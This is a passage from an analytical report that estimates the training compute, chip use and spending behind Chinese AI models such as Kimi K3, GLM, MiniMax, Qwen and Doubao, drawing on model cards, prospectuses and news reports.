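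Moonshot's reported total of 2.78 trillion parameters matches the published design. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 92 layers with 896 experts each. Each expert has three 3,584-by-3,072 tables, or 33 million parameters, so the experts total 2.72 trillion. Each token uses 16 experts per layer, or 48.6 billion active parameters. Another 55.6 billion active parameters are in parts of the model that process every token, such as attention and two shared experts. Adding these 55.6 billion to the 2.72 trillion gives the reported total.

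The launch post gave the total but not the active parameters. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, estimated about 65 billion active parameters, which was too low. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, so he took 16/896 of the 2.8 trillion total, which is 50 billion, and added about 15 billion for the parameters outside the experts. His estimate for the experts was almost right, but the rest of the model was more than three times as large as he had allowed for.

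K2 would have been a misleading guide, because the same calculation for K2 leaves only about 11 billion active parameters outside the routed experts. K3 has five times as many because Moonshot increased the number of layers from 61 to 93 and the number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens with one another, from 64 to 96. It also changed the type of attention and added a second shared expert. An estimate of K3's training compute based on Nesov's guess would have been 38% too low for any number of tokens. To work out a model's active parameters, analysts therefore need its full design as well as the share of experts in use. Moonshot released K3's design with the weights.

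### How much compute K3 could have used

With 104.2 billion active parameters, K3 needs about 6.3e11 operations per training token, 3.2 times as many as K2. The table applies this figure to different amounts of training data. The last two columns assume Blackwell chips running at 35% of the B200's 16-bit peak.

| Training tokens | Compute | GPU-hours | Time on 2,500 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion (about as many as K2) | 9.4e24 FLOP | 3.3 million | 55 days |
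| 20 trillion | 1.3e25 FLOP | 4.4 million | 74 days |
| 33 trillion (as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 2.1e25 FLOP | 7.3 million | 121 days |
| 40 trillion | 2.5e25 FLOP | 8.8 million | 147 days |
| 160 trillion | 1.0e26 FLOP | 35 million | 19 months |

K3's training compute was most plausibly between 9e24 and 2.5e25 FLOP. Moonshot had no obvious reason to train K3 on less text than K2, and it had already collected enough material to train K2.5 on 31 trillion tokens, although some of that may have been repeated. A run of 1e26 FLOP is very unlikely. It would have needed about five times as much data as V4-Pro, and 8,000 Blackwells running for three months at 35% utilisation would have completed only half of it. K3 may well have passed 1e25 FLOP, which it would have done at 16 trillion tokens. At 1e25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

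Unemployment Labs found that K3's starting weights match a GB200 or GB300, and estimated that Moonshot used 2,000–3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. At 35% utilisation, 2,000 chips could process 13 trillion tokens in 60 days, and 3,000 chips 29 trillion in 90 days. The midpoints of both ranges give about 20 trillion. As with V3, this figure is not independent evidence, because Unemployment Labs had to assume a token count to estimate the number of chips.

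The type of chip can't be inferred from the compute either. 华尔街见闻 guessed in July that Moonshot had the equivalent of several thousand Hopper chips but no large installation of GB200s. This was reasonable from the arithmetic alone, because five thousand H800s at 30% utilisation could have trained K3 on 18 trillion tokens in three months. Unemployment Labs' match now makes that guess doubtful.

The simple rule leaves out part of attention, which could matter more than usual for K3 because Moonshot trained it to handle texts of a million tokens. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, which condenses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The other 24 layers still compare each token with all the earlier ones. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that they have 96 heads, each working with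 lists of 128 numbers. The comparisons in these layers add about 1% to the rule's result on texts of 4,096 tokens, but on texts of a million tokens they bring the total to about four times the rule's result. If 1% of K3's training tokens came from texts that long, its total training compute would rise by only 3%.

Reinforcement learning probably had a larger effect. Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to imitate them. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that the company created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual machines in which the model can run programs, for training and evaluation. If each sandbox was used for one attempt at a task and the average attempt took 50,000 tokens, the total at eight operations per active parameter per token would be 2.1e24 FLOP, a sixth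 of what pretraining on 20 trillion tokens required. At 5% utilisation, this would take 5.3 million GPU-hours on Blackwells, more than the pretraining. The length of the attempts is a guess, and some sandboxes were used only for evaluation, but the example shows how far an estimate based on pretraining could understate the chip time behind K3.

### The 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency

Moonshot does advertise a 2.5-fold improvement in "overall scaling efficiency" for K3 over K2. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. To measure such a gain, a developer trains one series of models with the old recipe and another with the new one, varying the compute within each series, and records each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. If reaching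 a certain loss takes 1e23 FLOP with the old recipe and 4e22 with the new one, the new recipe is 2.5 times as efficient. According to a summary of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's figure comes from such curves.

The 2.5-fold gain compares the efficiency of two training recipes, so it would be the same whether Moonshot had trained K3 on 15 trillion tokens or 40 trillion. It also does not mean that K3 took less compute than K2, since with 20 trillion tokens K3's pretraining would have used about four times as much. If the gain held at that scale, reaching the same loss with K2's recipe would have taken about 3.1e25 FLOP, ten times K2's actual compute.

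Moonshot's abstract attributes the figure to the model's design and its training and data recipes, and lists infrastructure improvements separately. Some coverage instead treats the figure as a gain in training speed. 华尔街见闻 mentions systems engineering among the causes, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* includes Moonshot's software for spreading work evenly over the chips. Moonshot's explanation is more sensible, because faster software reduces the GPU-hours needed for a given number of operations but does not change how much a model learns from them.

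Using a smaller share of the experts probably accounts for only a minor part of the gain. In Moonshot's experiments for K2, which held the number of active experts fixed, a model with 32 times as many total experts as active ones needed 1.15 times as much compute to reach a given loss as a model with 48 times as many. K2 has a ratio of 48 and K3 has 56, so this change alone should have brought a gain of only a few per cent. Likelier sources are the new attention, better data and a change that lets each layer draw directly on the output of much earlier ones. Outsiders cannot easily check the total gain, because they would need Moonshot's training data to repeat the comparison.

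### US claims about Moonshot's chips

Six days after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He called this a breach of US export rules and also accused the company of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, although Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusations. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, also reports the US government's claim that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

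The quoted statement gives no number of chips, and the word "likely" suggests that Kratsios was inferring what Moonshot used them for. Unemployment Labs' later match supports his claim about the type of chip, but not about where the chips were.

In *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, Hess (2026) wrote in early November that US law still allowed cloud companies to sell computing time to Chinese customers. Kratsios's charge is therefore harder to support if Moonshot only rented GB300s in Thailand than if it bought servers for use in China.

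Evidence of Blackwells inside China appeared a few days later. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on documents showing that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 B300 servers there. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, the servers do not explain how Moonshot trained K3. At the normal eight chips per server, they would hold 256 chips, which at 35% utilisation could process only about 2.5 trillion of K3's training tokens in three months. K3's weights also match a chip with 152 cores, while B300s have 148. Moonshot could still have used the servers for experiments, reinforcement learning or answering users' questions.

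Moonshot was short of chips, and it paused new subscriptions after K3's launch because it could not meet demand. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company was seeking more Blackwells for a much larger successor to K3. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot searched Europe mainly for chips to run finished models but also asked about training clusters.

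The largest known deal was in Indonesia. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports, citing two people, that Moonshot gave up a plan to use Blackwells in a data centre there after the United States announced a rule against remote access by Chinese companies. At an assumed $4 an hour per Blackwell, $150 million would have paid for 37.5 million GPU-hours, or about 4,300 chips for a year. Pretraining K3 on 20 trillion tokens would take less than an eighth of those GPU-hours.

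Moonshot released K3.1-Pro in November 2026 and does not appear to have published its training tokens, chip count or GPU-hours. Moonshot may have made the model by training K3 further, as it made K2.5 from K2. If so, K3.1-Pro's total compute includes all the compute used to pretrain K3. The model would also have inherited K3's starting weights, so the fact that both models' starting weights match the same chips would not be new evidence about Moonshot's hardware.

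## Zhipu's GLM and MiniMax, two companies with published accounts

Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models and also calls itself Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. So did MiniMax, which makes language models and the video generator Hailuo. Each company had to publish a prospectus, which gives its spending on computing for research and development. Outsiders can therefore compare each company's training claims with its total compute bill, whereas for DeepSeek they have only estimates of the bill.

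### The GLM models

Zhipu publishes parameter and token counts for its main models. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on its first mixture-of-experts model, lists 32 billion active parameters and 23 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took 6 × 32e9 × 23e12, or about 4.4e24 FLOP. *GLM-5* (2026) lists 28.5 trillion tokens for the next generation, with 27 trillion in pretraining and about 1.5 trillion in three later stages with longer texts.

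| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4e24 FLOP |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8e24 FLOP |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 30 trillion | 3.2e24 FLOP |

GLM-5 took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and 30% less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The figure for GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model from August 2026, is less certain because it assumes that Zhipu trained once on the whole 30-trillion-token corpus described in 杨 (2026), *智谱发布今日上线并开源多模态模型GLM-5.3-Flash*. Zhipu trained a new base model for GLM-5.3-Flash rather than shrinking a larger one, according to a 2026 post on the Korean forum PyTorchKR.

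The larger models in the series reuse earlier work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists 753 billion total and 40 billion active parameters for GLM-5.2. The total is 9 billion higher than GLM-5's, a difference of about one GLM-5 layer, so the two counts may differ only in whether they include an auxiliary layer. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2. According to 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, Zhipu attributes GLM-5.3's better results entirely to post-training, with longer runs, more varied tasks and more reinforcement learning. A compute estimate based on pretraining tokens would therefore be the same for both models, although GLM-5.3 took more compute.

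The usual rule also fails for GLM-5.4, the newest model in the series, but for a different reason. Maier (2026) explains in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that Zhipu took the GLM-5 base model and trained it further so that each token passes through 28 of its 78 layers twice, making 106 layer passes in total. If the layers are about equal in size and 40 billion parameters are still active, each training token takes 36% more operations than the rule gives, or 3.3e11 instead of 2.4e11.

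Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November without a full technical account, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), so the number of extra tokens used to convert it to a looped model is a guess. In Zhipu's test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the looped version took about 10% more training compute than the ordinary one. If the same held for the full-size model, GLM-5.4 would have taken about 7.5e24 FLOP before post-training, and the conversion would have used some 2 trillion tokens. Zhipu plans to release the weights only after "necessary safety hardening", as quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet check the design.

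### What Zhipu discloses about its hardware

Zhipu is much less open about chips. The training infrastructure section of *GLM-5* explains how software saves memory and keeps chips busy, but it gives no chip type, chip count or GPU-hours. Elsewhere the report lists seven Chinese chip platforms to which Zhipu adapted the model, including Huawei's Ascend. Some articles, such as TechBriefly's *z ai launches glm 5 1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026), state that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips, but adapting a model to a chip may only mean making the finished model run on it.

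Two pieces of evidence suggest that Zhipu used Nvidia chips. Unemployment Labs matched the newest GLM models it could read to Nvidia's Hopper chips. Zhipu's engineers also describe trying a routine written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, during GLM-5's reinforcement learning, so they probably had Nvidia chips for at least some of that work. They rejected the routine because its results were not exactly the same each time, which made the model deteriorate within a few steps.

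The cluster size is a guess. On H800s at 30% utilisation, GLM-5's 6.8e24 FLOP would take 6.4 million GPU-hours. Zhipu would have needed about 4,400 chips to finish in two months, or 2,200 to finish in four.

### MiniMax-M1 and the $534,700 training run

MiniMax has been more specific about one of its runs. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model released in June 2025, states that the full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 H800s and would have cost $534,700 to rent. That is 258,000 GPU-hours over 21 days, which implies a price of $2.07 per GPU-hour. If the run lasted almost 22 days, the price was $2, the rate DeepSeek assumed. M1's reinforcement learning took 1.8 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1 together.

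The $534,700 covers both released versions of M1, because the version with shorter reasoning is an intermediate stage of the other. It does not cover MiniMax-Text-01, the model MiniMax started from, which has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax trained Text-01 on another 7.5 trillion tokens and then on worked examples of reasoning.

Training on those 7.5 trillion tokens took about 2.1e24 FLOP. At 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that would take 1.9 million GPU-hours and cost $3.9 million, seven times the published cost. These figures exclude the original pretraining of Text-01. At the same utilisation, each trillion tokens takes 258,000 GPU-hours, the same as the whole reinforcement learning run. The true cost may have been higher, because utilisation may have been lower. Seven out of eight layers in M1 use linear attention, which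 needs less compute than ordinary attention, but MiniMax later wrote that many linear attention designs are limited by memory speed even during training, which lowers utilisation.

The figure also covers only the successful run. MiniMax's engineers found that GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, performed badly on their model, and that small numerical differences between generating answers and training on them at first stopped the model from improving. They developed their replacement for GRPO partly through experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. MiniMax states clearly that the $534,700 is for reinforcement learning, so its claim is accurate, but quoting that figure as the cost of M1 leaves out most of the computing.

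### MiniMax-M2 and M3

For M2, MiniMax dropped linear attention and cut active parameters to 9.8 billion of 229.9 billion total. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports 29.2 trillion training tokens, with 19.9 trillion in the main phase and 9.3 trillion in a final phase with longer texts. The rule gives 1.7e24 FLOP, half the figure for DeepSeek-V3.

The rule omits attention, which matters for M2. The model has few active parameters, but each of its 62 layers compares every token with all the earlier ones, using 48 attention heads. If each head uses vectors of 128 numbers, as in GLM-4.5, these comparisons add 32% to the rule's result for texts of 8,192 tokens, the length MiniMax used before it began extending them. M2's pretraining would then have taken about 2.3e24 FLOP, or more if much of the final phase used texts near the maximum of 192,000 tokens. For GLM-4.5, the same calculation with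 texts of 4,096 tokens adds 14%.

MiniMax released M3 in June 2026. Unemployment Labs estimates that MiniMax trained it on 500–600 Blackwell chips, with a possible range of 200 to 2,000, assuming 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months. At that utilisation, 500 chips perform 2.0e24 FLOP in 60 days, and 600 chips perform 3.7e24 in 90 days. M3 therefore probably took somewhat more compute than M2 and less than GLM-5, but this comparison is rough because the wider range of chips corresponds to 8e23 to 1.2e25 FLOP.

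At the $70,000 per chip that Unemployment Labs assumes, MiniMax would have paid $35–42 million to buy the cluster. It more likely rented the chips. According to a note by Denain and Wu, the company used only cloud services for its research compute in the period before its listing. Renting 500–600 Blackwells for two to three months would cost $3–5 million at an assumed $4 per chip per hour.

### From the prospectuses to the share of final runs

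The prospectuses give total spending on research compute but no costs for individual models. In their study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu estimated those costs from the models' training compute and compared them with the totals. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute between October 2024 and September 2025. Zhipu spent $216 million between July 2024 and June 2025, or about 1.56 billion yuan at the study's exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

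Companies pay for much of a model's development before they release it, so Denain and Wu shifted the window of release dates by three months. They compared MiniMax's spending with the models it released in 2025, and Zhipu's with those released between October 2024 and September 2025. A large model released near either end of the window could still be matched with the wrong period's spending.

They converted each model's training compute into dollars with this formula:

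Cost = training compute ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of useful operations a chip performs in an hour. They used the H800's peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second for every model except M2. MiniMax trained M2 in 8-bit, and for that model they mistakenly used the PCIe card's peak rate. The mistake has little effect, because 23% utilisation of the wrong peak gives 3.5e14 useful operations per second, almost exactly what DeepSeek achieved with V3.

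Nobody outside the companies knows the utilisation or the rental price, so Denain and Wu simulated the total cost of all the models 50,000 times, each time with a utilisation and a price drawn at random. For pretraining, 80% of the utilisation values were between 15% and 35%, and 80% of the prices were between $1.50 and $3.00. The utilisation range for reinforcement learning was lower. Where a company had not disclosed enough to calculate a model's compute, they also drew the compute from a range. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

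Each draw of the simulation used the same utilisation and price for every model. This is sensible because a company's models share its engineers, chips and rental contracts. With separate values for each model, high and low errors would have partly cancelled, and the total would have looked more certain than it is.

The last column below multiplies the study's central share by the total spending.

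| Company | Period | Research compute | Share of final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |

The figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Denain and Wu had expected that companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods others have already tested. MiniMax's share fits this idea, but Zhipu's does not. The question remains open because the study covers only three companies and its error ranges are wide.

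### The Hailuo video model

MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on one model, its 2025 video generator Hailuo 02. The company did not publish enough to calculate the model's training compute. Denain and Wu estimated its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They consider the estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. That is weak support, since a model can sell well even if it was cheap to train.

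They describe the $18 million as about 40% of MiniMax's total training compute for the year, but it is 56% of the $32 million in the table, and they do not explain the difference. Without any Hailuo models, final runs' share of the bill falls to 12.2%, or $17 million, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Adding $5 million for Hailuo 02 raises the share to 16%. Adding $51 million, the top of the range for Hailuo 02, raises it to 48%, which is still a minority of the bill.

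The 12.2% is too low for MiniMax's other models, because the $141 million also includes research for Hailuo. If Hailuo's share of the $141 million matched its share of revenue, the other models' research compute cost $95 million, and their final runs accounted for 18% of that.

### GLM-4.5 as a share of Zhipu's bill

GLM-4.5 is a good worked example because Zhipu published its parameter and token counts and released it within the period the study covers. The simulation's middle values are about 23% utilisation and $2.12 per GPU-hour.

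| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per chip in an hour | 989e12 × 0.229 × 3,600 | 8.2e17 |
| GPU-hours | 4.4e24 ÷ 8.2e17 | 5.4 million |
| Rental cost | 5.4 million × $2.12 | $11.5 million |
| Share of research compute | $11.5 million ÷ $216 million | 5.3% |

Under the simulation's assumptions about utilisation and price, the 90% range for the cost is $5.7 million to $23 million, about a factor of two either side of the central estimate. GLM-4.5's pretraining therefore accounted for 2.6% to 11% of the year's bill. Including post-training and the attention compute that the rule omits would raise these figures somewhat.

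GLM-4.5 accounts for about two-fifths of the $27 million for all of Zhipu's final training runs. Its smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, has 12 billion active parameters and would add $4 million if Zhipu trained it on as many tokens. The remaining $11 million or so would cover every other model released in the period.

### Where the rest of the money went

The technical reports describe some of the experiments behind the models. While choosing M2's attention mechanism, MiniMax trained several variants of M2 on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens each and rejected them all. Training on a trillion tokens took 3.4% as much compute as M2's pretraining, so ten trials of that length would have taken about a third of M2's pretraining compute. Zhipu tested four alternatives to ordinary attention on a 9-billion-parameter model, training each on 190 billion tokens. The four tests together took 4e22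 FLOP, or 0.6% of GLM-5's pretraining compute.

Such experiments explain only a small part of the bills. M2's pretraining cost about $3 million at the study's middle values, so even ten long trials would have accounted for only $1 million of MiniMax's $141 million. Synthetic data and unreleased models may explain much of the rest, but neither company's published figures show how much.

Part of the money also paid for chips that sat idle during experiments, so final runs probably took a larger share of operations than of spending. If final runs reached 25% utilisation and all other work reached 10%, final runs would account for 26% of Zhipu's operations instead of 12%, and 42% of MiniMax's instead of 23%.

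### What the accounts can confirm

The spending reported in the prospectuses limits how much computing the two companies could have rented. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, Zhipu's $216 million compute bill would cover 72 to 144 million H800 GPU-hours, or 8,200 to 16,400 chips running all year. MiniMax's $141 million would cover the equivalent of 5,400 to 10,700 chips. If Zhipu had spent its entire bill on GLM-4.5, it could have used about 19 times the compute estimated from the model's token count. A secret run of 1e26 FLOP or more is therefore very unlikely.

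The limit is less certain for Zhipu than for MiniMax because Zhipu's $216 million covers only fees to outside compute providers, and the company also owns and leases some equipment. Denain and Wu believe that this equipment was little used for core research. If it was used more, Zhipu had more compute than the fees indicate, and GLM-4.5 used less than 5.3% of the total.

Within the limit, the accounts make small final training runs believable. MiniMax had $141 million for all its research, so it must have trained its several models for much less than $100 million each. Its $534,700 reinforcement learning run for M1 would be 0.4% of that total. A prospectus is also better evidence than a technical report, because a company that misstates its spending to investors risks legal penalties.

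But the accounts cannot confirm the cost of any particular model. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of final runs largely from the parameters and tokens that the developers reported, so the shares of 12.3% and 22.6% are not an independent check. If Zhipu had trained GLM-4.5 on twice as many tokens as it disclosed, the total bill and the estimated share of 12.3% would be the same, but the true share would be about 18%.

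The bills also leave out computing that other companies paid for. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to use as training data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, equal to only 0.3% of M2's pretraining text, but they could have improved post-training considerably. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and MiniMax could have benefited from some of that spending for no more than the price of using Claude.

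## Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao

Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develops the models behind the chatbot Doubao. Both companies have far more money than the start-ups. According to 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), Alibaba and Tencent together invested about 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) in AI in a single quarter, more than twice what DeepSeek raised in its first round of outside funding. Part of that money pays for data centres that serve cloud customers, so it is not a training budget. Alibaba discloses the size of most of its models and the amount of training text for some, but little about the chips used to train them, and ByteDance discloses less about its main models.

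### Parameters and tokens of the Qwen models

Alibaba puts parameter counts in the names of its open models. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones, as *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* confirms. Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model, so all 72 billion parameters are active. *Qwen2.5 / Qwen3*, a summary of Alibaba's technical reports, gives 18 trillion training tokens for the Qwen2.5 family and about 36 trillion for Qwen3.

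The table estimates pretraining compute using the usual rule. Where Alibaba has not disclosed the number of training tokens, the compute range is based on 20 to 50 trillion. The range for Qwen3-Max is calculated assuming that 3% to 9.4% of its parameters are active.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8e24 FLOP |
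| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8e24 FLOP |
| Qwen3-Max | over 1 trillion | not disclosed | 36 trillion | 6.5e24–2.0e25 FLOP |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | not disclosed | 2.0e24–5.1e24 FLOP |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | not disclosed | 1.1e25–2.9e25 FLOP |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion, plus lookup tables | 71 billion | not disclosed | 8.5e24–2.1e25 FLOP |

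The figures for the first two models exclude post-training and assume that each model was trained on all of its family's training text. Alibaba updated Qwen3-235B-A22B in July 2025 without disclosing the new training data, so the updated versions took more compute than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

### Why Qwen3 took less compute than Qwen2.5

The newer Qwen3-235B-A22B was pretrained on twice as much text as Qwen2.5-72B, but with 39% less compute. Alibaba had switched from a dense model to a mixture of experts, which cut the active parameters by more than two-thirds. Training on twice the tokens with 0.31 times the active parameters takes about 0.61 times the compute.

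A model can improve despite this because its total parameter count, rather than its active count, limits how much it can store. Qwen3-235B-A22B has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B. Training a dense model with 235 billion parameters on the same 36 trillion tokens would have taken 5.1e25 FLOP, more than ten times as much as Qwen3 took. Qwen3's post-training also taught it to reason step by step, which improves its answers.

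The saving in chip time was probably smaller than the saving in compute, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. If Alibaba's H800s had reached 40% utilisation on the dense Qwen2.5-72B and 30% on the newer Qwen3-235B-A22B, pretraining would have taken 5.5 million and 4.4 million GPU-hours respectively. Chip time would then have fallen by a fifth, while compute fell by 39%.

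### Qwen3-Max and the missing active parameters

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* reports over 1 trillion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, but not the number of active parameters. Alibaba did not publish the weights either, so outsiders must guess the share of active parameters from other models.

The compute estimate for Qwen3-Max depends heavily on the guessed share of active parameters. If the share is 9.4%, as in Qwen3-235B-A22B, about 94 billion parameters are active and pretraining took 2.0e25 FLOP. If it is 3%, as in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the estimate is 6.5e24 FLOP. Alibaba Cloud writes that the design follows the Qwen3 series, which supports the higher estimate. But developers tend to make larger models sparser, and Alibaba's own later models activate only about 4% of their parameters, which would give 8.6e24 FLOP. All of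 these estimates would be higher if "over 1 trillion" parameters means much more than 1 trillion.

Alibaba Cloud also reports that utilisation was 30% higher than for Qwen2.5-Max, its previous large model. This is a relative gain from an unstated baseline, so utilisation could have risen from 20% to 26%, or from 35% to 46%. The company adds that time lost to hardware failures on its "ultra-large-scale clusters" fell to a fifth of the earlier level, but again gives no number of chips or hours. *Alibaba Qwen 2.5*, an unofficial guide, puts Qwen2.5-Max's training data at over 20 trillion tokens, but the model's active parameter count is also unknown, so the comparison does not help to estimate compute.

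### Qwen3.8-Max and the missing tokens

Alibaba has disclosed the active parameters of its more recent models but not the number of training tokens. An unofficial *Model Overview* lists 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters for Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) says that Alibaba trained a version of Qwen3.5 on about 4 trillion additional tokens, almost half of them audio. If Alibaba used the 397-billion-parameter model, this took about 4e23 FLOP. The original training of Qwen3.5 probably took several times as much compute.

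In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model whose weights it published. The Qwen team's model card gives enough detail to check the parameter counts. The model has 92 layers with 512 ordinary experts each, and each expert has three matrices of 8,192 by 2,048, or 50.3 million parameters. These experts total 2.37 trillion parameters. Each token uses ten of these experts and one shared expert in every layer, which makes 51 billion active parameters. The attention layers add about 40 billion, if their gates are as large as the outputs they control, and the vocabulary tables add another 4 billion. The total is 95 billion active parameters, which matches Alibaba's figure.

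Each training token therefore takes 5.7e11 operations, slightly fewer than for Kimi K3. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Alibaba did not disclose the training data or methods. The next table shows what training on different amounts of text would require on H800s at 30% utilisation.

| Training tokens | Compute | GPU-hours | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 1.1e25 FLOP | 10.7 million | about 4,900 |
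| 36 trillion (as many as Qwen3) | 2.1e25 FLOP | 19.2 million | about 8,900 |
| 50 trillion | 2.9e25 FLOP | 26.7 million | about 12,400 |
| 88 trillion | 5.0e25 FLOP | 47.0 million | about 21,700 |

The middle of this table is the most plausible. Alibaba had already collected 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Qwen3.8-Max learned from text and images together from the start of pretraining, so images would have added to that supply. Training on 36 trillion tokens would cost $38 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is a small sum for Alibaba, although it would have needed thousands of chips in one cluster.

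The rule omits part of the compute used for attention, but this affects the estimate less than the missing token count does. Only 23 of the 92 layers compare each token with all earlier ones. These comparisons add about 13% to the rule's result for texts of 32,768 tokens and would double it for texts of 262,144 tokens, but developers usually train on texts that long only in a short final phase.

Reinforcement learning could add more compute. Alibaba trained the model on simulated office and coding tasks, some equivalent to several days of work. A single long task can produce many tokens, but without a count of tasks or tokens, outsiders can't tell how much compute this training used.

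### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, its newest large model, on 16 November 2026. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, Alibaba kept the total at 2.4 trillion parameters but reduced the active parameters from 95 billion to 71 billion. Each training token therefore takes 25% less compute. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, training took 1.5e25 FLOP, compared with 2.1e25 for Qwen3.8-Max on the same number of tokens.

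The model has another 328 billion parameters that store results for frequent sequences of words. In *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, Deutscher (2026) compares them to a cache. Looking up a stored result takes almost no arithmetic, so these parameters count toward the model's size but add little to its training compute. Deutscher also writes that the new architecture made training more efficient, but gives no figure.

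None of this can be checked against model weights, as is possible for Qwen3.8-Max, because Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

The closed weights also limit what outsiders can learn about Alibaba's chips. The newest Qwen weights that Unemployment Labs could read matched Hopper, but the group published its analysis four days before Qwen4-Max came out. On 4 December Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small model from the new generation, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Anyone can now test that model for a Blackwell pattern, but the result would not settle which chips Alibaba used for Qwen4-Max. Training a model with 3 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes only about 600,000 H800 GPU-hours, so Alibaba could easily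 have trained the small model on a different and much smaller cluster.

### What ByteDance discloses about its models

ByteDance's research division, Seed, develops the models behind Doubao, which has more than 200 million daily users. Its engineers' papers on training systems, such as *MegaScale-MoE*, show how efficiently ByteDance can use its chips. But estimating Doubao's training compute requires the number of active parameters and training tokens for the models deployed in the product.

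ByteDance does not appear to have published the number of active parameters or training tokens for Seed 2.0, the language model it released in February 2026. If the model has 30 to 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 to 40 trillion tokens, like other large Chinese models of the time, the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives between 3.6e24 and 2.4e25 FLOP. This range is based only on those other models, since it uses no information from ByteDance.

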